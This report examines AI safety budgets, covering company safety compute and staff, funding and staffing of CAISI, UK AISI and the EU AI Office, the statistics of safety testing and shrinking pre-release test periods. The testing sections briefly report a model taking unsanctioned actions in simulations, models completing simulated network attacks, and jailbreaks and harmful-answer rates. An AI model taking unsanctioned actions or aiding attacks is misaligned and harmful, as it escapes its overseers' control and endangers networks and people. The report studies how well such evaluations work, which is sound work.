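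Two proposals from November 2026 would make such figures easier to compare. Both come from a debate about "pacing", which means slowing AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would record a workload's GPU-hours and details such as its type, user and kind of chip. The company would then adjust for how powerful each chip is, sort the workloads into capabilities and other work, and publish each category's share of compute.

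Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work be classified as something else, because companies would have a reason to relabel it. Applying this rule to a safety budget gives a cautious figure like Anthropic's. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing AI development, but a safety budget measured this way would leave out a good deal of safety work. For example, the biologists who write and grade the invented company's tests cost $1.2 million but use almost no chips.

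The accuracy may also be too low for this purpose. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method is too easy to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and an audit with that error would easily detect the change. But if the error is six percentage points of total compute, the audit could not distinguish a company that devotes 6% of its compute to safety from one that devotes none. A safety team's own records of allocations and refusals would probably be more informative.

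### Counting safety staff

Outsiders can see staff more easily than chips, because people describe their jobs in public. In a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used these descriptions to estimate the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to provide figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. According to the version in Mint, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

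Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources to count people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, including aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and protecting users' mental health. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who had taken part in bug bounties (schemes that pay for reports of security flaws). Some of these people may not be full-time employees, which would make the count too high. But the search probably missed staff whose online profiles don't mention safety.

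OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own numbers. Anthropic objected that its safety work is spread across all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

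*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a narrower definition, counting only technical safety researchers, and puts 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are rough estimates, based partly on the companies' published research. Without Anthropic's 119 people, Glass.ai's total is 254 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Probably few of them are at xAI, where reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The broad definition therefore seems to produce a count several times as large as the narrow one, although recent hiring may explain some of the difference.

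The companies' objection is plausible, and they could settle it by publishing full-time equivalents, which add up the fractions of people's time that go to safety. If 2,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on safety, they add up to 100 full-time equivalents, and Glass.ai would probably have missed nearly all of that work. Engineers who work on a product can often fix a problem faster than a separate team. But none of the 2,000 could spend a month building a biology test, and their managers might cut the 5% first when a launch date is close. A reviewer should ask for the full-time equivalents and, separately, for the number of people who work only on safety. Even if the true total at the four companies were three times Glass.ai's, it would be only about a tenth of their staff.

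### Company filings and the AI Safety Index

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances and risks. Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and the press reported on it in September. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and told investors that the returns on it were unclear. The same report says that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, which confirms that there is a limit on what safety research receives but does not indicate its size.

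Anthropic publicly filed for an IPO on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, reports that the filing gives a headcount of about 5,300. These are totals for the whole company, so calculating safety's share would also require separate figures for safety spending and staff.

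The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest independent ranking of AI companies, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which is safety spending. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published it in July. The institute also sent the companies a survey asking how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety research teams. Five companies returned it, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without giving staff numbers.

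The spending figures OpenAI gave the institute were for work outside the company, so they don't show how much its own testers have to spend. The OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm, had committed to investing at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as one of its main areas, and OpenAI had set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health.

For Anthropic, an outsider can at least attempt a rough calculation. If R&D used half of the $8.95 billion, and the July week was typical, then safety computing cost about $270 million in six months:

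$8.95 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 ≈ $270 million

If R&D used all of it, the figure would be about $540 million. Either amount is many times CAISI's annual operating budget of about $15 million. But the one-half share is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the salaries of everyone who works on safety.

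## Measuring what a public AI body has to spend

A government produces several budget figures for the same body in the same year, and most of them are not money the body can spend. This complicates the search for CAISI's spending limit, which should otherwise be easier to find than the limit on safety work at Anthropic because government budgets are public. During 2026, figures of $10 million, $15 million, $20 million, $28 million and $100 million all circulated for CAISI, and each was accurate for some stage of the budget process.

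### From a budget request to a filled post

An American agency sends its budget request to its department, the department sends it to the White House budget office, and the president sends a final version to Congress. In June 2026, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), Congress was still working on NIST's budget for fiscal year 2027, and NIST was already turning to its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. A request therefore reflects the tests that seemed necessary more than a year before the money arrives.

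Congress then acts in two separate steps. An authorization sets up a programme and permits spending up to a certain amount, but only an appropriation provides the money. A programme can have an authorization of $20 million and an appropriation of zero. It can also receive money without a law of its own, as CAISI has every year. After the appropriation, the executive branch still reviews the agency's plan for spending the money.

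The money then has to turn into people, and other limits apply:

staff = min(A / c, H, P)

Here A is the money available for staff, c is the yearly cost of one employee, H is the number the body may hire, and P is the number of qualified people who will accept the pay. Suppose a testing centre has $14 million for staff, who cost $350,000 each. It may hire 30 people, and 18 qualified people will accept the pay. It can afford 40 people but will have 18, and doubling its appropriation would not add anyone at the same pay. If it raised pay until each employee cost $500,000, it could afford only 28 people, but if the higher pay attracted ten more qualified people, it would have 28 staff instead of 18.

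### CAISI's appropriation, loan and request

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the text reproduced by Federal Budget IQ. Because CAISI's figure is a maximum, NIST could give it less and still follow the instruction. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

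The $15 million figure includes borrowed money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to update their technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund's managers began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment in February 2024 and have favoured full repayment since May 2025. If CAISI's loan follows either policy, CAISI will owe $5 million to $10 million, equal to between six months and a year of its appropriation. In June 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered and then withdrew an amendment on reimbursing loans, according to the committee's record. A planner should treat $15 million as a temporary ceiling and subtract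 the repayments from later years.

The president's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Other accounts put the request at $27 million, which is the $10 million appropriation plus the same $17 million increase.

Under NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, its whole AI programme would grow from $56 million to $73 million and from 93 posts to 127. Since the programme and CAISI would both grow by $17 million, CAISI would apparently get all of the new money, and probably all 34 new posts. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per employee, those posts would cost about $12 million a year, leaving roughly $5 million for compute, contracts and rising costs. NIST expects the equivalent of only 25 new employees in the first year, because hiring takes time.

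The same request would cut funding for most of the rest of NIST. Excluding one-off projects added by members of Congress, NIST's total would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million. CAISI works with other parts of NIST. For example, the Department of Commerce expects it to collaborate with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on international standards. CAISI could therefore get nearly three times as much money but less help from the rest of NIST.

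### The $20 million authorization

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISI its own statute and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Transformer reports that a House rule prevents introduced bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that CAISI's ceiling is $20 million. The amount was not based on an estimate of what CAISI's duties would cost.

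The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment in June to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to the House rule, and both explanations may be true. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher amount but didn't want to undermine the bill's progress. The committee then approved the bill unanimously at $20 million.

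The authorization would be lower than the president's request. It might not prevent Congress from appropriating $28 million, since CAISI has operated without an authorization, but it would give opponents of the increase an argument. The difference matters because the request would just cover the $26 million cost of IFP's "limited" version of CAISI, while the authorization would not. Both are far below the $84 million that IFP estimated for the full set of tasks.

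### The 2027 appropriation in December 2026

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without an appropriation. Congress had passed a stopgap law (a continuing resolution) that keeps most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that by 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none.

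The commerce, justice and science appropriations bill funds NIST. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft in November that would provide $81.1 billion in all (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Gates and Szakal report that the House version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million. That is slightly less than the president requested and 14% less than in 2026. If CAISI got its full increase from that total, other programmes would have to absorb the cut.

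Congress will most likely pass another stopgap funding law, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). If it doesn't, federal agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year. The White House wants the stopgap to last until 31 March 2027, and some Democrats prefer February. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) explains that such laws can include "anomalies", which are exceptions for programmes that cannot manage on last year's money. The White House has asked for several, and the examples Akin and Trapnell give include submarines, missile defence, a Moon programme and fighting wildfires, but not CAISI.

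If the stopgap lasts until 31 March and Congress then gives CAISI the full $28 million, CAISI will have spent about $5 million by then, at a rate of $10 million a year. It will have $23 million left for the next six months, more than four times what it spent in the first six. It could buy compute quickly, but it could hardly recruit and clear dozens of specialists by September. The money might not be lost, because NIST can carry some funds over, and it carried $81 million of uncommitted money in its main research account into fiscal 2026. But the tests would still come a year late. Until Congress acts, CAISI has to plan for $10 million plus whatever remains of the loan.

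### Pay, departures and leadership at CAISI

A larger appropriation would make the hiring rules more important. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He also said that testers who could easily earn more in the private sector were hard to recruit, and that the government should attract them for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports.

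H.R. 9363 would help a little by letting the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the ordinary federal scale, with the vice president's salary as the maximum. IFP's costing implies 148 technical staff, so only about one in ten could get the higher pay. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-person limit, but withdrew it because the right number was unclear. The limit applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the power to appoint ordinary staff, so a strict reading could limit the whole centre to 15 new employees. The committee is very unlikely to have intended this, and the wording should be corrected before it has to be applied.

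CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST lost more than 700 jobs after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. The laboratory's director, Kevin Stine, said it was concentrating on fewer priorities and would give emerging technologies adequate resources. This approach probably protects AI work better than most, but at the expense of other security work. The official in charge of NIST's encryption checks said his team had reduced its backlog to about six months despite the departures, and would have done much better without them.

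An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called CAISI "tiny" and described problems that more money would not solve. CAISI had no permanent leader. The government had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's managers to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politicians or the technology industry influence its findings, while others thought closer contact with the president might bring it more attention and money.

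A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Losing three senior people from its daily work would reduce a small centre's capacity, even if its budget stayed the same.

### Unfilled posts at the EU AI Office

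The EU AI Office gets its posts through the EU budget, and EU staff rules limit what it can pay. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported, which would have brought it to about 160. In June 2026 it had more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July it had 145, about 20 more than in autumn.

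Transformer found several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed. The top of that range is well below the $195,200 maximum on CAISI's ordinary scale, and AI companies pay their best technical staff far more than either. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. At least two employees also left for UK AISI.

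Senior posts were also slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Office had a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If this is the same job under a different title, it may have taken well over a year to fill.

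Two of the Office's units matter most for frontier models. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, examines how the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In June the Commission put the safety unit's staff at "over 40", most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 in July, but the two figures may include different kinds of contract. Politis reports that the two units together employed 71 people in August. The Commission had advertised contract jobs in both and expected about 40 more positions during 2027.

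These 71 people are the closest match for Pour Demain's 2030 target of at least 160, which covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. The Office's total of 145 therefore doesn't show how close it is to that target. Even 71 is probably an overcount, since the compliance unit also deals with other parts of the AI Act. If the Commission filled all 40 new positions and nobody left, the two units would have 111 people, 49 short of the target. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in these two units, nearly three times their present size.

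The Office gets some outside expertise from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from the EU's cybersecurity agency. But its duties are growing. Christoph noted that a package of changes to the AI Act would make the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI inside very large online platforms. The package also delays other rules, but this does not reduce the Office's work on general-purpose models.

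Recruitment was the Office's binding limit in 2025, so the 2027 posts will help only if that has changed. The whole Office has recently grown by about two people a month, and at that pace it would need around 20 months to fill 40 positions. Advertising the posts before they become available should save some of that time.

### What UK AISI's larger budget has bought

Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts CAISI's loan as funding and the Associated Press does not. Both estimates imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

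The UK AI Security Institute has used its money to hire staff. By August 2025, about two years after its launch, it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles. Besides its freedom on pay, it can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU AI Office, which has a law to enforce, grew more slowly, so these freedoms probably mattered as well as the money.

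CAISI's size is less certain. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI has about 80 people at most. At IFP's rate, 80 employees would cost $28 million a year, nearly twice CAISI's funding. Either CAISI has well under 80 employees, or they cost less than IFP assumed, or other parts of NIST pay for some of them.

The evidence that more money produces more findings is weaker. Transformer cites the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This fits the difference in size between the two bodies, but companies decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have found flaws that nobody published. CAISI also tests foreign models, which an American company's documents would not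 cover. A fairer comparison would count the serious flaws that each body reported to developers and the staff time spent finding each flaw.

Influence is even harder to attribute to money. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An institute could have or lack such connections whatever its budget. CAISI's appropriation was the same in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, so a lack of money can't explain why it lost a director and stopped publishing in 2026.

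### Whether CAISI lacks money or authority

Transformer argues that CAISI's main weakness is that neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to it. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved GPT 5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls took it offline, and CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to shape the decision, and the tests apparently had little effect on it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that with $20 million CAISI could do much the same work as it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

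H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a legal basis but little authority. CAISI would still test American models only under voluntary agreements, and the bill expressly denies its director any power to regulate or enforce. The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to, and could not publish a company's information without its consent. The most useful change might be to guarantee the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would then at least be present when officials decided what to do about a model like Mythos.

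The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. It would move CAISI out of NIST, authorize $100 million, and make CAISI license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI companies. Developers would need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice. But part of the $100 million would pay for new duties, because CAISI would have to examine applications, inspect auditors and defend its decisions.

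Judging by the other two bodies, CAISI seems to need more than authority. The EU AI Office can demand a model and fine its developer, but it still needs people who can test what it receives. UK AISI has no such powers, but it finds flaws that companies acknowledge. CAISI's budget and salaries limit how many good tests it can run, and its weak position in government limits what happens to the results. If Congress raised CAISI's budget but the administration still stopped it from publishing, it would mostly produce more reports that few people could read. A right to be heard would also be of little use if CAISI lacked the staff to test the model under discussion. Anyone judging CAISI's budget should therefore consider both its resources and its authority, and assess them separately.

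UK AISI's main constraint is the least certain of the three. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it is more likely to run short of access and time before release than of money.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Tests American models by agreement, tests foreign models and supports standards; cannot enforce | Tests models before and after release, advises ministers and researches safeguards; cannot enforce | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; can demand documents and access, require changes and impose fines |
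| Money | Up to $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years; president's request for fiscal 2027 is $28m | About $80m–90m a year | €46.5m at the start |
| Staff | Probably fewer than 80 | About 250, including 90 technical (August 2025) | 145 (July 2026); 71 in the compliance and safety units (August 2026) |
| Binding limit | The appropriation; pay and hiring rules would probably be next | Probably access to models and time before release | Recruitment: pay, slow procedures and the citizenship rule |

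## What a limited testing budget can show

Once planners know the budget, they can work out what the tests it covers would show if everything went well. Suppose the invented company requires that its model give out dangerous instructions in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the budget covers 30,000 trial conversations. Even if the model gives out no dangerous instructions in any of them, the result supports a limit of only about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the rate the company allows.

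### The rule of three

If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers want to rule out every failure rate that would make a clean result unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means less than 5%. So they solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that a model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The probability that the model meets the requirement also depends on how likely it was to do so before the test, so it need not be 95%.

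| Clean trials | Failure rate they support | Cost at $2 a trial | Cost at $100 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $3 million |
| 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | $600,000 | $30 million |

A $2 trial might be a short conversation that another model grades. A $100 trial might be a long task for an agent, with a person checking the result. At $100 each, the 30,000 trials would use the company's entire $3 million testing budget.

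The smaller test is also poor at catching bad models. A model that fails three times as often as the requirement allows would still get through 30,000 trials without a failure about 41% of the time.

A single failure weakens the bound considerably. If the true failure rate were about 4.74/n, a test of n trials would produce one failure or none only 5% of the time. So after one failure in 30,000 trials, the testers can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. After one in 300,000, they can claim about 1 in 63,000, which misses the requirement. To meet it with one failure, they would need about 474,000 trials, and the extra 174,000 would cost $17.4 million at $100 each.

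Planning for 300,000 trials and running the rest only if a failure turns up gives the model two chances to pass, so a model exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the testers have a new model, and the old trials no longer count in full.

A test that allows no failures also rejects some good models. A model that fails once in a million conversations is ten times safer than required, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 trials. If the testers plan 474,000 trials from the start and allow one failure, the same model passes 92% of the time. Whoever approves the budget should know about both options before the tests begin.

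### Why AI trials break the rule's assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that nobody is deliberately looking for a failure, none of which is safe to assume for an AI model.

The company's 2,000 runs per round, for example, were ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. A model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again, so the ten attempts are worth less than ten separate tasks. A standard correction is:

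effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 runs provide about as much information as 364 independent ones. A round with no failures would then support a failure rate below about 1 in 120, rather than the 1 in 670 that the rule of three gives for 2,000 independent runs.

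Because a model's answers vary, repeating the same prompt can still reveal risks, and differences between models, that a single answer would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When only the most likely answer to each request was counted, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

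Trials also have to resemble the conversations the model will have after release. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Results from an earlier model may not apply to a newer one either. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

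The model tested may also differ from the one customers get. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in training) that did better on cyber tasks. The newer version completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real.

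Attackers are the hardest problem for the rule of three, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting them, and a skilled attacker will look for a better prompt first. The rule can describe accidental failures in ordinary use, but measuring how long skilled people need to break the safeguards is more informative about deliberate misuse.

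The grader matters too. If it catches only half of the failures, the testers need twice as many clean trials for the same bound.

### Token budgets and capability tests

Success is the worrying result in a test of dangerous capabilities, and a model can fail because the testers stopped it too early. Testers usually limit an agent's tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. If more tokens would have produced more successes, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

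UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled.

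Under that pattern, the last few points take the most tokens. The institute gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. On that trend, each doubling of the token budget adds a little over 5 points, and another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

A low token limit reduces measured performance most on the longest tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster. Someone who sets safety rules from the low-budget figures could therefore misjudge both current ability and how soon models will reach the next threshold.

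The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models more tokens than published evaluations typically do:

| Test | Typical token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
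| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains on the last two varied a lot between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. Still, a planner who multiplied every budget by ten would waste most of the money on HealthBench. Letting the models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five tests by 6 to 17 points and may be a cheaper improvement.

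McFadyen and colleagues also give a simple check for whether a budget was large enough, which needs no new runs. The testers compare the score at the full token limit with the score the same runs had reached at half of it:

growth at the limit = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of points that a tenfold increase would add if the trend continued. The researchers treat the curve as nearly flat if the result is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a rise of about 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to fail the check. On the institute's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

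A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because better tools or prompts might raise the whole curve. The AISI researchers who read records of test runs also warn that software bugs can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise solve.

At least for cyber tests, a generous token limit is not very expensive. The AISI runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. A team with $3 million would gain little by saving on tokens, though harder tests can cost much more per run.

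One way to set the limit is to divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and compare the result at different budgets. Each success is expensive at very low limits, because almost nothing succeeds, and at very high ones, because the testers keep paying for agents that have already made a fatal mistake. The institute and Irregular suggest looking for the limit in between where the cost per success is lowest. That is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it could miss the hardest attacks, which a well-funded attacker might pay for anyway. A test for severe dangers should therefore use a higher limit.

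### The cost of the December 2026 cyber results

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

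Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. If the mean costs were close to these medians, the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in total. Building the simulation took five months, so AISI probably spent far more on building it than on running it.

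Under the earlier limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50. At the median run's price per token, $50 buys about 22 million tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million would probably have produced a score of zero.

The rule of three's logic also applies to successes. Twelve successes in 12 attempts support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, under the test conditions. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its 12 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. A small number of runs can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one.

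UK AISI describes the results as a minimum, and better tools or bigger budgets might improve on them. However, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the results are a lower bound for the network as tested, not for the harder one the institute meant to build. The tests also had the models' safeguards turned off and no security team defending the network, so they measure what the models can do, not how often a real attack would succeed.

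### Shorter testing periods, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

An agent that needs nearly two days per run is hard to test in a week, especially if the testers find a fault in the test and have to start again.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one person testing o3 who called the change "reckless".

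TechBriefly (2025) reports that people involved in the GPT-4 tests said they found some worrying capabilities only after two months. On o3's schedule, they would have stopped testing long before then.

The sources also said that OpenAI had neglected its most demanding tests. It had promised to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning its models (training them further on specially collected data). This takes time and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for these tests. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the final versions it released.

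OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation works well for tests that already exist, since a company can run thousands of them overnight. It is less useful for making discoveries like the GPT-4 ones, if those came from people exploring an unfamiliar model. The institute's experience with Mythos Preview is a reason to check each time whether a checkpoint is nearly identical to the final model.

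OpenAI later did more on fine-tuning. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks and changed the procedure in response. When external evaluators lack compute, a review like this may be a better use of their time than a small version of the company's test.

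According to the same post, outside testers get early checkpoints, sometimes without safeguards, and their pay never depends on the results. OpenAI reviews what they publish. The post doesn't specify how many days testers get.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The test lasted four working days, whereas the EU's Code of Practice describes 20 as appropriate for most risks, although OpenAI's own tests may have started earlier. Four days were enough because the cyberattack simulation was ready and a typical run took less than a day.

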